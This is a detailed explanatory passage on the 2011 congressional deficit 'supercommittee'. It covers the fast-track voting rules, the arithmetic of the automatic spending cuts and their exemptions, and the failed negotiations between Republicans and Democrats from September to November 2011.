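The majority leaders of the House and Senate, or members they designated, would introduce identical copies of the supercommittee's bill "by request," a phrase used when the sponsor does not necessarily support a bill. The bill would then go to the standing committees, which could not change it or hold it past December 9.

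In the Senate, opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill before debate on it starts. Senators must first agree to take up the bill, through a motion to proceed, and opponents can usually debate that motion without limit. To stop them, supporters need 60 votes. They must also wait two days of session before holding the vote, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Supporters may have to repeat this process for a major amendment and again for the bill itself.

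Title IV removed these obstacles. For the first two days of session after the committees released the bill, the majority leader could move to proceed to it, and after that any senator could. The Senate would vote on the motion at once, without debate, and a simple majority would decide. If the motion failed, supporters could try again. Once the Senate had taken up the bill, it could not turn to other business without unanimous consent. Senators had at most 30 hours to consider it, including votes and roll calls, and each party leader controlled half. They could not amend the bill, postpone it or send it back to committee. They would then vote on passage, and 51 votes would be enough if all 100 senators took part.

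The House has no filibuster, but the majority party's leaders normally decide which bills reach the floor, and they can hold back a bill that most of their party opposes. Title IV let any member get around them. If a committee still had the bill after December 9, a member could move to remove it from the committee, with 20 minutes of debate on the motion. Once the committees had finished, a member could move to take up the bill, with no debate on that motion. The hypothetical bill might therefore have passed with the votes of nearly all the Democrats and about thirty Republicans, even if Boehner had refused to schedule it.

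House debate would last two hours. Members could not offer amendments, and the minority would lose its usual last chance to change the bill, a motion to send it back to committee. The Congressional Research Service expected that the House might use its Rules Committee to set similar terms, as it typically does for bills whose procedure is set by statute. The House would have had good reason not to change the text, because an amended bill would no longer count as the Supercommittee's and would lose its protection from a Senate filibuster.

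Neither chamber could amend the bill, so the House and Senate would pass the same text and have no differences to negotiate. The Constitution still requires both to pass the same numbered bill, so one chamber would hold its final vote on the other's copy. If the bill raised taxes, that vote had to be on the House copy, because revenue bills must start in the House. The President could then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

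### Where the guarantee ended

A member could force a vote on whether to take up the bill, but a majority could refuse. In the House, one refusal was final because nobody could make the motion again. This was slightly narrower than the guaranteed up-or-down vote people commonly described, in which members would accept or reject the bill as written. A majority that refused to take up the bill would presumably have defeated it anyway, so the difference might not have changed the outcome, but it did let legislators kill the bill without voting directly on its contents.

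More seriously, none of these rules applied unless seven committee members agreed. Six members with a detailed plan had no more right to a vote than the sponsors of any other bill. The right also expired if the committee had not voted by November 23, more than 13 months before the cuts would begin. Congress could still replace the cuts during that time, but only with an ordinary bill, which would normally need 60 votes to advance in the Senate.

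Each chamber could also change the procedure under its constitutional power to set its own rules, which Congress explicitly acknowledged in Title IV. The House could adopt different terms by majority vote, and the Senate could do so by unanimous consent. A party leader alone could not set the rules aside, but they did not bind a later majority.

Even if everyone followed the rules, the bill needed majorities in a Republican House and a Democratic Senate and, unless Congress could override a veto, Obama's signature. The Congressional Research Service thought the need to pass two chambers controlled by different parties was perhaps the greatest indirect restriction on what the committee could propose.

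Congress had sometimes used a stronger design. Under the military base closure process, which began in 1988, a commission's list of bases took effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Opponents had to win both chambers and probably override a veto. By the Senate Budget Committee's count, Congress used the process five times, closing more than 300 bases. Brookings' *Congressional Super Committees*, written while Boehner's and Reid's drafts were still competing, recommended the same approach for the deficit. It argued that requiring Congress to approve the plan would give conservative House Republicans the most leverage, because either chamber could defeat the plan.

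The commentary also explained why Congress was unlikely to take this advice. It cited the political scientist Kenneth Mayer, who argued in 1995 that legislators gave up control over base closures because the subject was narrow and they broadly agreed that some bases had to close. In 2011 the parties disagreed about whether to raise taxes at all, and few legislators would have let seven colleagues settle the question.

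Congress did use the stronger design elsewhere in the same law. After the first $400 billion, each further increase in the debt limit would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Obama could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The committee's bill, by contrast, needed a majority in both chambers to pass.

### Winning votes without amendments

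The ban on amendments was meant to keep the two halves of a bargain together. In the hypothetical bill, Republicans might accept a tax increase in exchange for Medicare cuts, and Democrats might accept the cuts in exchange for the tax increase. If the House could then remove the tax increase, or the Senate the Medicare cuts, neither party would have much reason to agree. The ban also prevented party leaders from making small changes to win the last few votes.

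Political scientists Regina Smyth and William Bianco examined how a bill might get those votes. Sides (2011) published an excerpt from their analysis in *On Potential Deals in the Super-Committee* on November 8, two weeks before the deadline. They started from NOMINATE scores, which use past votes to place each legislator on a two-dimensional map. They then calculated each chamber's "uncovered set," the outcomes that majority voting is likely to produce. One proposal covers another if it beats that proposal in a majority vote and also beats everything that proposal would beat. The uncovered set consists of the proposals that no other proposal covers.

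Smyth and Bianco found that the committee might agree on many deals, but that only two kinds could plausibly pass. In the first, House Republican leaders would use their influence to accommodate moderate Senate Democrats. This was most likely if the leaders expected voters to blame their party for a failure, and less likely if Republicans thought they could escape the defense cuts some other way. In the second, which required that failure seem likely to do little political damage, Democrats would give House Republicans most of what they wanted to avoid the automatic cuts. The second prediction looks doubtful in hindsight, since the exemptions for Social Security and Medicaid gave Democrats less reason to concede.

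Their point about votes is more persuasive. Even a deal with strong bipartisan support on the committee would need votes from legislators who disliked it. Leaders usually win these votes with side payments, which are benefits offered in return. Examples in the full paper, as quoted by Thurber, include committee assignments, campaign contributions, joint campaign appearances and minor modifications to the deal. But the deal was mostly about the size of government, which left leaders little room to offer concessions on unrelated policies. And after the committee voted, they could not modify the bill at all.

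Leaders would therefore have had to find the wavering members of both chambers, learn what each one wanted and get it into the text before CBO prepared its final estimate. After that they could offer only favors outside the bill. Because the committee never produced a bill, nobody found out whether leaders could have won enough votes this way. Thurber takes the paper to mean that the procedure left party leaders with little influence. But according to the rest of the passage he quotes, in practice no deal could pass without leaders in at least one chamber working for it.

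Bianco and Smyth later tested a broader version of the argument in *The Bicameral Roots of Congressional Deadlock* (2020), using the major laws enacted since the Second World War. They found that Congress is less likely to pass such laws when each party controls one chamber, as in 2011, than under other arrangements, including when one party holds Congress and the other the presidency. Once they accounted for this, polarization between the parties had no effect. The result suggests that removing the filibuster left the larger obstacle, split control of Congress, in place. However, it rests on only a handful of Congresses with divided chambers. Two of those passed Gramm-Rudman and the Budget Control Act, each attached to a debt limit increase that Congress could not put off for long.

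## How the automatic cuts were calculated and what they spared

Under Gramm-Rudman, the size of an automatic cut depended on the deficit forecast, so an optimistic forecast could make the cut disappear. In 2011 Congress avoided this problem by fixing the total in advance. If no Supercommittee bill became law, OMB would start from $1.2 trillion and follow a formula in section 302 of the Budget Control Act. The Congressional Research Service noted in November 2011 that the total would stay the same even if deficits turned out larger or smaller than expected. The cuts would therefore not guarantee any particular deficit.

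### From $1.2 trillion to $55 billion a year

The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of Automatic Budget Enforcement Procedures* (2011), published on September 12, gave the committee an idea of what to expect. The first part of the arithmetic takes four steps:

1. Start with $1,200 billion and subtract whatever an enacted committee bill would save. With no bill, the full $1,200 billion remains.
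2. Subtract 18 percent, or $216 billion, for the interest the government would save by borrowing less. This leaves $984 billion.
3. Divide by the nine fiscal years from 2013 to 2021, which gives about $109.3 billion a year.
4. Take half from defense and half from everything else, or about $54.7 billion each.

If a committee bill saved *D* billion dollars, each half of the budget would lose this amount every year:

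(1,200 − *D*) × 0.82 / 18

The required reduction was divided by 18 because it was spread over nine years and split equally between defense and nondefense spending. In a Congressional Research Service example, a bill saving $900 billion would have reduced the annual cut to $13.7 billion for each half. Each additional $100 billion in agreed savings would have lowered each half's annual cut by about $4.6 billion.

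The defense half of the cuts is simple to express as a percentage because more than 99 percent of defense spending comes from annual appropriations. The act capped these at $546 billion for fiscal 2013, so a $54.7 billion cut came to 10.0 percent. The dollar amount would stay the same while the caps rose, so the rate would fall to 8.5 percent by 2021.

As in 1990, the President could exempt military personnel if he notified Congress by early August. Personnel had cost $121.3 billion in fiscal 2010, about a sixth of the defense budget. Exempting that much in 2013 would have raised the cut to weapons, maintenance and other defense programs to nearly 13 percent.

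### How the Medicare limit raised other cuts

The nondefense half was more complicated because of Medicare. CBO expected $1,107 billion of nondefense spending to be open to cuts in fiscal 2013. Nearly half of that, $542 billion, was Medicare spending that the act protected from any cut larger than 2 percent.

Without this limit, every program in the nondefense half would have lost about 4.9 percent, and the protected part of Medicare would have lost about $27 billion. The limit reduced Medicare's loss to $11 billion. OMB then had to cut the remaining $16 billion from the other programs, which raised their cut to 7.8 percent.

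| Nondefense spending, fiscal 2013 | Open to cuts ($bn) | Cut without the limit ($bn) | Cut with the limit ($bn) | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare under the limit | 542 | 27 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Other mandatory programs | 63 | 3 | 5 | 7.8% |
| Discretionary programs | 501 | 25 | 39 | 7.8% |

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the limit would reduce Medicare's cut over nine years from $256 billion to $123 billion. Nondefense discretionary programs would absorb $116 billion of the $133 billion difference, and other mandatory programs would absorb $17 billion. The discretionary programs would lose $322 billion in all, more than a third of it because Congress had limited Medicare's cut.

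As Medicare grew, its 2 percent cut would rise from $11 billion in 2013 to $17 billion in 2021, leaving less to cut from the other programs. Their cuts would fall from 7.8 percent to 5.5 percent.

CBO made these estimates 16 months before the cuts were due, but the cuts would be based on OMB's figures. In September 2012 OMB put the 2013 cuts at 9.4 percent for defense and 8.2 percent for nondefense discretionary spending. The American Institute of Physics gave the example of NASA's science budget, which would lose 8.2 percent of its $5,085 million, or $417 million, with no details yet about which missions would lose money. The rates that took effect in March 2013 were lower, at 7.8 percent for defense and 5 percent for nondefense discretionary spending, according to Nextgov's *OMB details sequester cuts in report to Congress* (2013).

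### The exempt programs

CBO expected mandatory spending to total $24 trillion from 2013 to 2021. About 70 percent of it was exempt from the automatic cuts, and another $6.1 trillion was Medicare spending that could be cut by no more than 2 percent. That left about $725 billion, or 3 percent of the total, subject to the full rate.

The Congressional Research Service listed many of the exempt programs with their funding for fiscal 2010. These were among the largest:

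| Exempt program | Funding in fiscal 2010 ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Social Security | 701 |
| Medicaid | 293 |
| Federal retirement and disability programs | 157 |
| Veterans' programs | 124 |
| Refundable tax credits | 109 |
| Food stamps | 69 |
| Supplemental Security Income (cash aid for poor people who are elderly or disabled) | 51 |

The penalty also did not change taxes. Refundable tax credits, which can pay money to people who owe no income tax, were the only large item on this list in the tax system, and exempting them protected their recipients.

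Because so much of the budget was exempt, a fairly small overall cut meant large cuts to the remaining programs. In fiscal 2014 the automatic cuts would reduce total federal spending by only about 2.5 percent but lower the defense cap by 9.8 percent and the nondefense cap by 7.4 percent. Discretionary spending made up 31 percent of the budget that year and would take 85 percent of the cuts. Defense alone made up 16 percent of the budget and would take half of the cuts.

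### What each party stood to lose

Republicans stood to lose mainly on defense, where spending over nine years would be $454 billion lower. The act's original caps set a single limit on all discretionary spending from 2014 on, so a future Congress could spend more on the military by spending less on domestic agencies. If the committee failed, separate defense and nondefense caps would apply through 2021, and Republicans could no longer protect defense this way unless Congress changed the law.

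The total size of the discretionary cuts was much less threatening to Republicans. According to the Congressional Research Service's figures, House Republicans' budget resolution for 2012 had already proposed about $730 billion less in discretionary spending from 2013 to 2021 than the act allowed. The penalty would reduce discretionary spending by $749 billion over the same years. Republicans could therefore get roughly the total reduction they had proposed, without a tax increase, if they accepted that about 60 percent of it would come from defense.

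Democrats stood to lose $294 billion from annually funded domestic programs. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Education, and Housing and Urban Development received the most of this money before the cuts. But the White House's fact sheet on the deal emphasized the exemptions for benefit programs.

The White House also said that any Medicare cuts would affect only the "provider side." Medicare would pay hospitals, doctors and private health plans 2 percent less but would not directly reduce patients' benefits. California Healthline's *Congress Plans Monday Vote on Framework To Avoid Federal Default* cited a CQ Today warning that lower payments could still make it harder for patients to get care. It also quoted Representative Raúl Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, who dismissed the deal and said that Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security now seemed to be "on the chopping block."

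The committee was the larger danger to these programs, though Grijalva's fear was reasonable. The committee's bill could have cut Social Security and Medicaid benefits or, to Republicans' concern, raised taxes. The automatic cuts could do neither. The July talks had broken down over taxes and benefit cuts, and on each issue the party with the most to protect was safer with the automatic cuts than with a deal.

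The automatic cuts would give neither party its main demand. Democrats would get no new revenue, and Republicans would get no lasting change to Social Security or Medicaid and only a small reduction in Medicare payments. Most of the cuts would come from spending that Congress set every year.

### Why the penalty would save less than $1.2 trillion

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the penalty would reduce deficits by $1,057 billion through 2021, or about $1.1 trillion, for three reasons.

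The first was timing, because the formula cut budget authority, which is permission to commit money, while the deficit depends on when the money leaves the Treasury. An agency may sign a contract for a ship or a building in one year and pay for it over several. In fiscal 2013, for example, cutting defense budget authority by $55 billion would reduce actual defense spending by only $33 billion. About $60 billion of the total savings would come after 2021, too late to count.

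Some cuts would also cost the government money elsewhere. Premiums for Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, are set to pay a fixed share of the program's costs, so if Medicare paid doctors less, it would collect less in premiums from enrollees. CBO put the cost of this and similar effects at $31 billion.

Finally, CBO expected interest savings to total $169 billion, less than the $216 billion Congress had assumed in the formula. The savings would build slowly, from $1 billion in 2013 to $44 billion in 2021, as the debt grew less than it otherwise would have.

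Even the full $1.2 trillion was less than the committee's goal of $1.5 trillion. In *Super Committee Savings Target Was 150% of Sequestration*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget explains that Congress meant these figures to differ. The extra $300 billion was not needed to cancel the automatic cuts, but it would have allowed a larger increase in the debt limit.

After the cuts began, the group estimated that they would save only about $1.01 trillion. It attributed some of the further decline to lower interest rates, which meant that borrowing less would save less interest. The law that delayed the cuts by two months reduced the savings by another $15 billion. It replaced some of the lost savings with revenue from retirement-account changes that led people to pay taxes earlier.

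The penalty for failure was slightly smaller than it looked. To cancel automatic cuts that CBO expected to save about $1.06 trillion, the committee had to find $1.2 trillion in savings elsewhere. A deal could spread the savings more sensibly and include taxes, but Congress would have to vote for a larger total.

### Uniform cuts in 2013 and lower caps afterward

The penalty would work differently in its first year. By January 2013, the fiscal year would be three months old and agencies would already have some of their money, so the President would order a sequestration, canceling part of the funding in every discretionary account that was not exempt. Within each half of the budget, all these accounts would lose the same percentage. Agencies would have to fit a full year's cut into the remaining nine months.

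The act left Congress one possible way around the first-year cuts, which canceled money it had already provided but did not lower the 2013 caps. The Congressional Research Service thought Congress could presumably appropriate more money for that year after the sequestration, as long as the total stayed within those caps. This would require a new law, but Congress would not have to repeal the automatic cuts.

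From 2014 to 2021, OMB would instead lower the discretionary caps before Congress wrote each year's appropriations. In 2014 the defense cap would fall from $556 billion to about $501 billion, and the nondefense cap from $510 billion to about $472 billion. Congress could then decide which programs to cut. A uniform sequestration would follow only if appropriations exceeded a cap, and it would apply only to the category, defense or nondefense, that was over its cap. Nonexempt mandatory programs would be sequestered every year.

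These later cuts were less crude but still large, and they came on top of the caps that the act imposed regardless of what the committee did. The Congressional Research Service projected that, with both in place, total discretionary spending would not return to its 2011 level until 2021, even before adjusting for inflation.

The change in method also affected the exemptions. In 2013 the sequestration would spare all veterans' programs, including those funded by annual appropriations. From 2014 on, the annually funded programs would have to compete with other domestic spending under the lower cap, while mandatory veterans' benefits would remain exempt.

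The caps rose to accommodate any money that Congress and the President labeled as emergency funding or as funding for overseas military operations, and the act set no limit on how much they could label this way. The Congressional Research Service warned that the emergency exception gave future Congresses a possible way to weaken the cuts.

### The two delays

The automatic cuts did not become legally binding until January 15, 2012, the deadline for enacting a committee bill. No bill could qualify after the committee missed its own deadline in November, so this first delay served no further purpose.

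The second delay was much longer, because the President was not due to order the first cuts until January 2, 2013, almost a year after the trigger date. In the meantime, the law required the cuts, but no agency had lost money to them.

The Congressional Research Service suggested in August 2011 that the penalty might also encourage lawmakers to agree on another deficit bill during that time. But the formula subtracted only savings from a committee bill enacted by January 15, 2012. If Congress had passed an ordinary bill in June 2012 that saved $1.2 trillion by raising taxes and cutting Medicare, the automatic cuts would still have taken effect in full unless the bill also canceled them. After the trigger date, Congress had to agree on both new savings and how much of the penalty they should replace.

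The formula continued to apply after the first cuts. In its report for fiscal 2016, the Office of Management and Budget still started from $1.2 trillion and assigned $54.667 billion to each half of the budget.

### Why the debt limit could rise without a committee bill

The act raised the debt limit in three steps: $400 billion at once, then $500 billion, then at least another $1.2 trillion. The last step was the same size as the automatic cuts because Republicans had insisted that spending cuts match any new borrowing. The spending caps would save $917 billion, enough to match the first two steps. The other $1.2 trillion in savings would come from a committee bill, the automatic cuts or both. The debt limit could therefore rise by $1.2 trillion even if the committee agreed on nothing.

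The savings matched the increase in the debt limit less closely than they appeared to. The government would use the new borrowing authority within about two years, while the savings would take until 2021 to arrive. CBO's September estimate also lowered the combined savings from the caps and the penalty to about $2 trillion, slightly less than the $2.1 trillion increase.

Congress included another automatic cut to keep spending cuts matched to increases in the debt limit. If Congress blocked the $500 billion increase, OMB would have to cut spending "forthwith" by $400 billion, the amount the first increase had already added to the limit. This was very unlikely, since Congress would probably have had to override a veto to block the increase.

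The committee could affect only the last $300 billion of borrowing authority. Congress could obtain that amount without the committee by sending a balanced budget amendment to the states, which required a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

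## The negotiations, September to November 2011

The committee needed at least one vote from each party to approve a bill, and the four party leaders chose members who were unlikely to break with their party.

| Appointed by | Members |
|---|---|
| Harry Reid, Senate Democrats | Patty Murray (co-chair), head of the party's Senate campaign committee; Max Baucus, chairman of the Finance Committee; John Kerry, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee |
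| Nancy Pelosi, House Democrats | James Clyburn, third-ranking House Democrat; Xavier Becerra, vice-chairman of the House Democratic Caucus; Chris Van Hollen, senior Democrat on the Budget Committee |
| Mitch McConnell, Senate Republicans | Jon Kyl, second-ranking Senate Republican; Rob Portman, a former OMB director; Pat Toomey, a member of the Joint Economic Committee |
| John Boehner, House Republicans | Jeb Hensarling (co-chair), chairman of the House Republican Conference; Dave Camp, chairman of the Ways and Means Committee; Fred Upton, chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee |

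Five of the twelve members (Murray, Clyburn, Becerra, Kyl and Hensarling) held posts in their party's congressional leadership. Murray, one of the two co-chairs, was also running the Democrats' 2012 Senate campaign during the negotiations.

All six Republicans had signed a pledge against raising taxes, as had most of their party's members of Congress, according to *Super committee had glimpse of elusive compromise* (2011). Grover Norquist, the head of Americans for Tax Reform, wrote the pledge, and Kerry later called him "the 13th member of the super committee." The Democrats would cut Medicare and other benefit programs only in exchange for new revenue, and they wanted much of it to come from people with high incomes.

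### Public hearings and private talks

The committee met in public five times. It held an organizational meeting on September 8, then heard testimony on the growth of the debt (September 13), taxes (September 22), discretionary spending (October 26) and earlier deficit plans (November 1). Members spent the first three weeks discussing how often, when and where to meet. Murray and Hensarling agreed to take turns holding the gavel.

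The mood was friendly at first. Kerry and Portman went cycling together, and members bought each other lunch. The Republicans conferred twice a day almost from the start, while the Democrats were less organized. But serious bargaining began only on October 25, according to *The Deficit Deal That Wasn't* (2011). That left four weeks before the deadline, or slightly less under the 48-hour rule.

At the last hearing, Erskine Bowles of the Simpson-Bowles commission told the members, "I am worried you're going to fail." He also outlined a compromise that would save another $2.6 trillion. According to *Bowles Plan Offers Path to Compromise*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, he looked for figures between the two parties' offers. For example, he suggested saving $300 billion on discretionary spending, where Republicans had proposed $250 billion and Democrats $400 billion.

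The full committee did not meet in public again. The journalist Mike Allen, quoted in Political Wire's *Why the Supercommittee Failed* (2011), dated its last private meeting to October 26. After that, members mostly negotiated in smaller groups.

### The main offers

The two sides exchanged dozens of proposals in the last month, according to Newsday. The table shows the most important ones. It measures new tax revenue against current policy, a baseline in which Congress extends all the Bush tax cuts. The totals include savings from lower interest payments but not from the August spending caps.

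| Offer | Total savings ($bn) | New tax revenue ($bn) | Health savings ($bn) | Tax rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, October 25 | 3,000 | 1,300 | 475 | Bush tax cuts expire for high earners |
| Republicans, October 26 | 2,200 | 40 | 685 | Tax reform with no net revenue; no rates published |
| Democrats, early November | 2,300 | 1,000 | 400 | Left to a later tax reform |
| Toomey plan, November 7 | 1,350 | 290 | 275 | Top rate falls from 35% to 28%, others in proportion |
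| Democrats, November 11 | 1,500 | 400 | 275 | No change; Bush tax cuts left for later |
| Republicans, November 17 | 643 | 3 | Not published | No change reported |

Baucus presented the first Democratic offer. More than $800 billion of its revenue would have come from letting the Bush tax cuts expire for high earners. The offer would also have tied Social Security benefits to a measure of inflation that rises more slowly. HeraldNet's *Super failure* reports that two of the six Democrats refused to support it because cost-of-living increases would have been smaller. An accompanying jobs package would have reduced the total savings to about $2.7 trillion.

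Republicans rejected the offer the next day and made their own, which they said included $640 billion in revenue. CRFB's *Competing Outlines Emerge from the Super Committee* broke this down into $440 billion in government fees, possibly including higher health insurance premiums, and $200 billion that Republicans expected tax reform to produce by making the economy grow faster. Official budget estimates count such fees and premiums as spending cuts and do not count revenue from faster growth. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank critical of the Republican plans, found only about $40 billion in actual tax increases (*Republican Plan Contains Minuscule Revenue Increase Alongside Deep Cuts in Medicare and Medicaid*).

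Members of both parties used the current-policy baseline, which settled one of the disputes the Budget Control Act left open. The choice greatly affected the figures. Under the Simpson-Bowles assumption that the tax cuts for high earners would expire on schedule, the first Democratic offer would have raised only $434 billion in revenue, and the first Republican offer would have lost $826 billion.

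The same change turned the Toomey plan from a gain of $290 billion into a loss of about $500 billion. Against CBO's current-law baseline, its rate cuts alone would cost nearly $7 trillion, about twice what the plan would raise by limiting tax breaks. Both parties could therefore cite accurate figures, Republicans to call the plan a painful concession on taxes and Democrats to call it a tax cut.

Both parties also wanted to use savings from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. CBO's projections kept war spending at its 2011 level for ten years, so troop withdrawals already planned appeared to save more than $1 trillion. Democrats wanted to spend some of this on the jobs package and on preventing a scheduled cut in Medicare's payments to doctors. According to Democrats quoted by WBUR (2011), Republicans had proposed using $690 billion of it to offset the cost of limiting the alternative minimum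 tax, a parallel income tax that was reaching more households.

The Senate Budget Committee's *Deficit Reduction Framework of Supercommittee Democrats* (2011), a hostile one-page breakdown of the Democrats' early November offer, left out the war savings and counted the jobs package and the doctors' payments as new spending. On that basis, the offer had $983 billion in new revenue and only $277 billion in net spending cuts.

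### The Toomey plan and the Democratic reply

On the evening of November 7, seven members met in Baucus's private office at the Capitol: Toomey, Portman, Upton and Camp for the Republicans, and Kerry, Baucus and Van Hollen for the Democrats. They started with a Democratic proposal for $1 trillion in new taxes, $1 trillion in spending cuts and $300 billion in economic stimulus, and one Republican thumped the table.

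The Democrats' proposal specified only $350 billion of the new taxes and left the other $650 billion to a future tax reform, which Republicans also wanted. Treasury & Risk (2011) reported that the benefit cuts would take effect only after Congress rewrote the tax code or a separate trigger took effect.

Toomey then offered to raise $250 billion by limiting deductions, while lowering tax rates for everyone. Most news reports put the figure at $300 billion, but sources differ on where the rest came from. *Super committee had glimpse of elusive compromise* adds $50 billion from faster economic growth, while CBPP's *Plan From Toomey, Other Republicans Not a First Step Toward Balanced Deficit Reduction* adds $41 billion from using the less generous inflation measure in the tax code. Estimates of the plan's total savings range from $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The table uses the $1.35 trillion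 estimate from CRFB's *Democrats and Republicans Making Efforts Toward a Deal*, which excludes growth effects.

The offer, whatever its exact amount, was the first from a Republican on the committee to include substantial new tax revenue. The Democrats said it was too little, but Kerry began looking for ways to build on it, such as selling federal leases and charging wealthier people more for Medicare. A Republican aide said there was "real optimism" when the members left the room.

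The optimism soon faded. Democrats accused Toomey's staff of leaking the plan to the Washington Post the next day, before they had fully considered it. They also concluded from an analysis by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation that the plan would give multimillionaires an enormous tax cut.

Republicans, by contrast, saw the plan as limiting deductions used mainly by wealthy households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Super committee' well short of a deal, members say*. CBPP replied that the plan left alone the low tax rates on capital gains and dividends, the tax break most valuable to the rich. It also thought the limits might follow a proposal by the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein to cap certain tax breaks at 2 percent of a taxpayer's income. Feldstein estimated that 71 percent of the revenue from his proposal would come from people with incomes below $200,000.

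CBPP opposed the plan and had to guess at some of its details. But the Joint Committee on Taxation's preliminary estimates for a similar plan with a slightly higher top rate support CBPP's main point. People with incomes above $1 million would have saved an average of more than $30,000 a year, on top of what they would gain from extending the Bush tax cuts.

The plan also caused trouble among Republicans because it conflicted with the tax pledge. BenefitsPRO (2011) reported that it had exposed divisions within the party. Hensarling refused to offer more than $300 billion unless the Democrats proposed a way to control the long-term growth of Medicare and similar programs. "I'm not moving this particular offer," he told reporters on November 16, according to Treasury & Risk (2011).

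By then the Democrats had made a much smaller demand. On Friday, November 11, Murray walked to Hensarling's office and told him that they accepted the framework of the Toomey plan but wanted to negotiate how to reach its total. Their new offer matched the plan's $875 billion in program cuts, including $275 billion in health savings. It also included $400 billion in tax revenue, which CBPP's *Latest Democratic Offer Includes Further Compromise, Matches Overall Numbers of Toomey Proposal* describes as matching the Republican figure. That description is a little generous, since about $100 billion of the Republican figure depended on faster economic growth. By conventional estimates, the Democrats were still asking for roughly $110 billion more in revenue than the Republicans had offered.

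Larger differences remained over tax rates and Medicare. Toomey would have set tax rates permanently below the Bush levels, while the Democrats would have left Congress to deal with the Bush tax cuts later. Toomey would also have raised the Medicare eligibility age from 65 to 67, and the Democrats would not have. The Democrats also left out his proposal to slow Social Security cost-of-living increases, though their own October offer had included it.

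Republicans rejected the offer, and each side felt it had made the only real concession. A Democrat complained that his party "got naked in the room" while the Republicans kept their overcoats on. A Republican aide said his side had "showed some leg" and received nothing for it.

Even so, the two sides came closest to a deal that weekend. Camp, Upton and Portman were considering a proposal with more revenue than Toomey's, and on Sunday night Kerry, Baucus and Van Hollen met in Murray's office to discuss it. *The Deficit Deal That Wasn't* reports that they tentatively agreed on tax rates, revenue, spending cuts and changes to Social Security and Medicare. By Monday the tentative agreement had collapsed. Democratic aides said that Republicans had backed away from meaningful revenue, while a Republican aide said that Democrats had "moved the goal posts." Because nobody published the proposal,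 outsiders cannot check either claim.

### Party leaders, lobbies and the defense cuts

The party leaders mostly stayed in the background until the final week. Obama published his own deficit plan in September. On November 11 he called Murray and Hensarling from Air Force One, at the start of an eight-day trip to the Pacific, and in effect told each of them to call when they had a deal. Reid and Boehner met that week or early in the next, but Reid said there was nothing to bring to the leaders until the committee had something to show them, as Roll Call's *Leaders Meet as Clock Ticks* (2011) reported. Thurber found that none of the leaders pushed hard in public for an agreement, and that if they applied pressure in private, it did not work.

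Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, was more active. He called committee members almost every day and made a secret trip to the Capitol in the final week. He then told workers at a submarine plant in Connecticut that the committee should "suck it up" and do what was right for the country.

Lobbyists seem to have had more contact with the committee than many members of Congress did. According to Thurber, AARP (which represents older Americans), health care organizations and unions spent heavily to prevent cuts to the programs they cared about. CRFB instead pushed for a deal worth at least $4 trillion, but few other groups joined it.

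Some activists openly wanted the committee to fail. Daniel Mitchell of the libertarian Cato Institute urged Republicans to "take the sequester and declare victory." On the left, Robert Borosage of the Campaign for America's Future told progressive members of Congress that the committee "must fail." In *Uneasy Next Steps on Deficit*, Krawzak (2011) attributed such views to opposition to either tax increases or spending cuts.

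Thurber writes that within a month of the start of negotiations, some legislators were already discussing how to undo the automatic cuts, especially those to defense. Several Republican senators made similar statements in the following weeks, and John McCain and Lindsey Graham said they were working on a plan to protect the Pentagon.

### The last week

On November 16, Democratic staff members leaked Murray's reply to the Toomey plan because Republicans had been claiming that no reply existed. The next day, Boehner took Reid a much smaller Republican offer, worth $643 billion. According to Reuters (2011), Boehner's aides said it included $229 billion in "new revenues and fees," while Democrats said it would raise only $3 billion in taxes, by closing a tax break for corporate jets. Both could be right if nearly all the $229 billion was fees. CBPP counted about $542 billion in spending cuts,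 $3 billion in revenue and nearly $100 billion in interest savings.

Under the act's formula, this offer would have reduced the annual cut to each half of the budget from $54.7 billion to about $25.4 billion. Reid rejected it outright.

Reid's chief of staff, David Krone, and Boehner's top aide, Barry Jackson, kept negotiating. Newsday reports that Reid and Murray had approved the talks, but that Pelosi and Van Hollen were annoyed when they learned of them. On Friday, November 18, Krone turned down one of Jackson's tax proposals. Someone leaked the details within moments, and the talks collapsed.

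Members made one more attempt over the weekend and on Monday. Kerry had been discussing a last tax plan with Portman for days, and he ran into Kyl when both were giving television interviews. Kerry proposed several hundred billion dollars in new revenue and left the details, including the top rates, to the regular tax committees. His proposal postponed the hardest decision, as Hensarling had earlier suggested, but Republicans rejected it as too little and too late.

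### The announcement and the blame

Murray and Hensarling announced the failure in a written statement on Monday, November 21, after the stock markets closed. They said it would "not be possible to make any bipartisan agreement available to the public" by the deadline. Democrats had wanted the two to appear together, but they could not arrange it, according to The Fiscal Times' *Super Committee*.

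Both parties' explanations left out inconvenient parts of the negotiations. Toomey said Democrats would not agree to meaningful deficit reduction "without $1 trillion in job-crushing tax increases," although their November 11 offer had asked for $400 billion. Kyl said Democrats were "never willing to do the entitlement reforms," but they had matched Toomey's proposed health savings without raising the Medicare eligibility age.

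On the Democratic side, Reid said that Republicans "never came close to meeting us halfway," according to PBS NewsHour's *Deficit 'Supercommittee' Throws in the Towel* (2011). Yet Toomey had offered revenue that most of his party had pledged to oppose. Kerry said that Republicans had refused one revenue figure after another, from $1 trillion down to $250 billion. The last figure seems to conflict with Toomey's offer, unless Kerry meant revenue without lower tax rates attached. On television the day before the announcement, Kerry said the only obstacle was the Republicans' insistence on extending the Bush tax cuts, PBS NewsHour's *Supercommittee Headed for Failure* (2011) reported. That explanation fits the November offers better, although the parties also still disagreed over Medicare.

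Others blamed Obama. Jeff Sessions, the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, claimed in the committee's *Sessions Remarks On Supercommittee Announcement* that the president had "wanted a campaign issue instead" of an agreement. Obama blamed Republicans in Congress who refused to listen to "the voices of reason." Portman gave a less partisan explanation, saying that the automatic cuts had made it easier to avoid hard decisions on taxes and mandatory spending.

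The public was somewhat more inclined to blame Republicans, but the results depended on the question.

| Poll, November 2011 | Republicans | Democrats | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/ORC, November 11–13 | 42% | 32% | 19% |
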